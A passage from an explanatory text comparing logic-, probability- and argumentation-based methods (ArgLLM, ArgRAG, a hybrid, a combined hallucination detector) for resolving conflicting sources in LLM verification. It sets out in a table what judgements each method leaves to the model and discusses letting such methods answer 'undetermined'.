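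### What the model still has to judge

All of these methods avoid explosion, but each leaves a different judgement to the model.

| Method | What the model supplies | What the rules work out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraconsistent logic with a model's truth values | whether it can verify and refute each basic statement | what follows, and which statements are in conflict |
| Probabilistic logic | the probability of each fact, if no records or trained network provide it | the probability of the conclusion |
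| ArgLLM | the arguments, which side each is on, and their strengths | the strength of the claim |
| ArgRAG | which passages support or contradict the claim and each other | the strength of the claim |
| Han and colleagues' hybrid | the contradictions, the credibility of each passage, and the final verdict | which passages to accept |

Some systems combine several of these methods. *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026), for example, presents a hallucination detector that uses logic rules, argumentation and probabilities. Combined systems still depend on their inputs. Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal, where code derives verdicts from audited quotations, had the same limitation, since its outcome depended mostly on the auditing model.

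The methods also differ in whether they can leave a question open. The paraconsistent logic can represent both that the sources conflict about the plant and that none of them gives the month. ArgLLM, ArgRAG and the hybrid, as tested, always answer true or false, so they would have to give an unsupported verdict on the original question about pump 7. A designer could let the graph methods answer "undetermined", for instance when the score is from 0.4 to 0.6. Both results of the DF-QuAD example, 0.6 and 0.45, would then be undetermined, and the misjudged attacker would no longer change the verdict.
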